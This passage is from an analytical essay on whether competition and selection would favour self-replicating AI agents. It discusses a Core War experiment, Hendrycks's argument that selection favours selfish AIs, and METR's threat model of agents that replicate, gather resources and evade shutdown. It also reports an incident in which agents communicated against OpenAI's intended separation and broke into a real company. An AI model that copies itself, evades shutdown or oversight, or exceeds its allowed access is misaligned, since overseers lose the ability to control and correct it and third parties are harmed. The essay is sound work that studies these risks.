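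They first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. The language model's first attempts beat only 1.7% of these opponents on average. After 1,000 rewrites per opponent, the evolved warriors collectively beat or tied with 96.3% of them. But each evolved warrior was a specialist, and on average beat or tied with only 27.9%.

Across 96 separate Core War runs, later champions beat or tied with a larger share of human-written warriors that they had never met. Their results against these opponents also grew more alike across runs, although their code did not. This convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could see it only by averaging over many runs. The router malware families Kaiten, Qbot and Mirai similarly all ended up with routines for killing rivals, but their developers could copy each other's code. The Core War runs were independent, so shared competition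 alone can push separate programs towards similar behaviour.

Kumar and colleagues also counted cycles in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. They found 77% fewer cycles when each new warrior faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one. Cycles matter for displacement because a variant that has just won can lose to one it displaced earlier. An author who tests a variant against old rivals as well as current ones should produce winners that last longer, and language models could make such testing easier.

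The experiment resembles malware development in which a language model writes the code. The researchers' program chose which warriors to keep, and a champion did not spread by copying itself from one game to the next. The experiment is good evidence of how competition affects code written by a language model, but it provides no estimate of s for agents that copy themselves.

### The dispute over selection

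Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, and that selfish species typically have an advantage over those that are altruistic towards others. AI agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people may therefore last longest. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and counts any trait that expands an AI's influence at people's expense as selfish. One example is helping to build more intelligent AIs that people understand less well.

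This argument doesn't require agents to copy themselves. If companies replace workers with AI systems and keep the ones that perform best, those systems multiply as Rebirth Reborn did, because people sell and reuse them. The buyers then do the selecting, and they also want systems that follow instructions, so selection could favour obedience. Hendrycks's side can reply that buyers can judge a system's performance much more easily than its safety, which is the point of the example about AIs that are harder to understand.

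METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers agents that copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. The summary adds that METR gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat than to tests of general autonomy and adaptability. AI developers have also given autonomous replication lower priority. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a category that does not hold up releases.

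#### Few variants and exact copies

One reason to expect weak selection is that few models could take part. Three of the open-weight models that Air and colleagues tested completed the whole process. Hintze asked models to write a genome that could reproduce. Five of the nine leading models managed it, as did two of the seven mid-sized open-weight ones, but none of the eighteen smaller ones did. Selection among so few models would stop once the best one had replaced the others.

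But there are more variants than models, because an agent also inherits its instructions and harness. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of runs against the first server, none against the second and 78% against the third. The weights were the same each time, so the difference came from the situation and the wording of the instructions. Anyone can edit the instructions, and Mirai, which started as a single program, had 33 groups of control servers within months of its release.

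Exact copying seems a stronger objection. Hintze concludes that an agent that copies its weights "benefits from fidelity and can switch its mutation off", so its evolution limits itself. That is a good reason to doubt that such agents would adapt over many generations as organisms do.

AI agents that copy themselves exactly could still displace one another. Both versions of Code Red copied themselves exactly, and the faster one still took nearly all the machines. Selection can act on differences that already exist between variants, even if no new ones arise within either line. Developers release new models every few months, and these would supply such differences.

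#### Human control

Some evidence supports people who expect strong human control over AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute thought in 2025 that models would probably fail under real conditions, and suitable servers are still scarce. OpenAI's agents in July ran entirely on the company's processors, and METR found that activity on the agents' message board dropped sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the runs had ended.

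The same incident also weakens the institute's caveat where hacking is concerned. The agents communicated for days although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and they broke into a real company. The incident provides less evidence about the later steps, because the agents were looking for information, not for machines to run copies on.

The effects of human control may also last for a while after it ends. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI types that behave differently. While people are in control, the model penalises types that act in their own interest when they replicate. When control ends, selection starts to favour other types, but the make-up of the population does not change at once. Good behaviour shortly after control ends is therefore poor evidence of what selection will eventually produce.

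How long the change takes depends on what counts as a generation. One of the paper's illustrations follows six types over 200 generations. For agents that copy themselves as fast as the chain from Canada to India, which took 54 minutes per copy, 200 generations take seven and a half days. If a generation is instead a new model that a company releases every six months, 200 generations take a century, and people have 200 chances to intervene.
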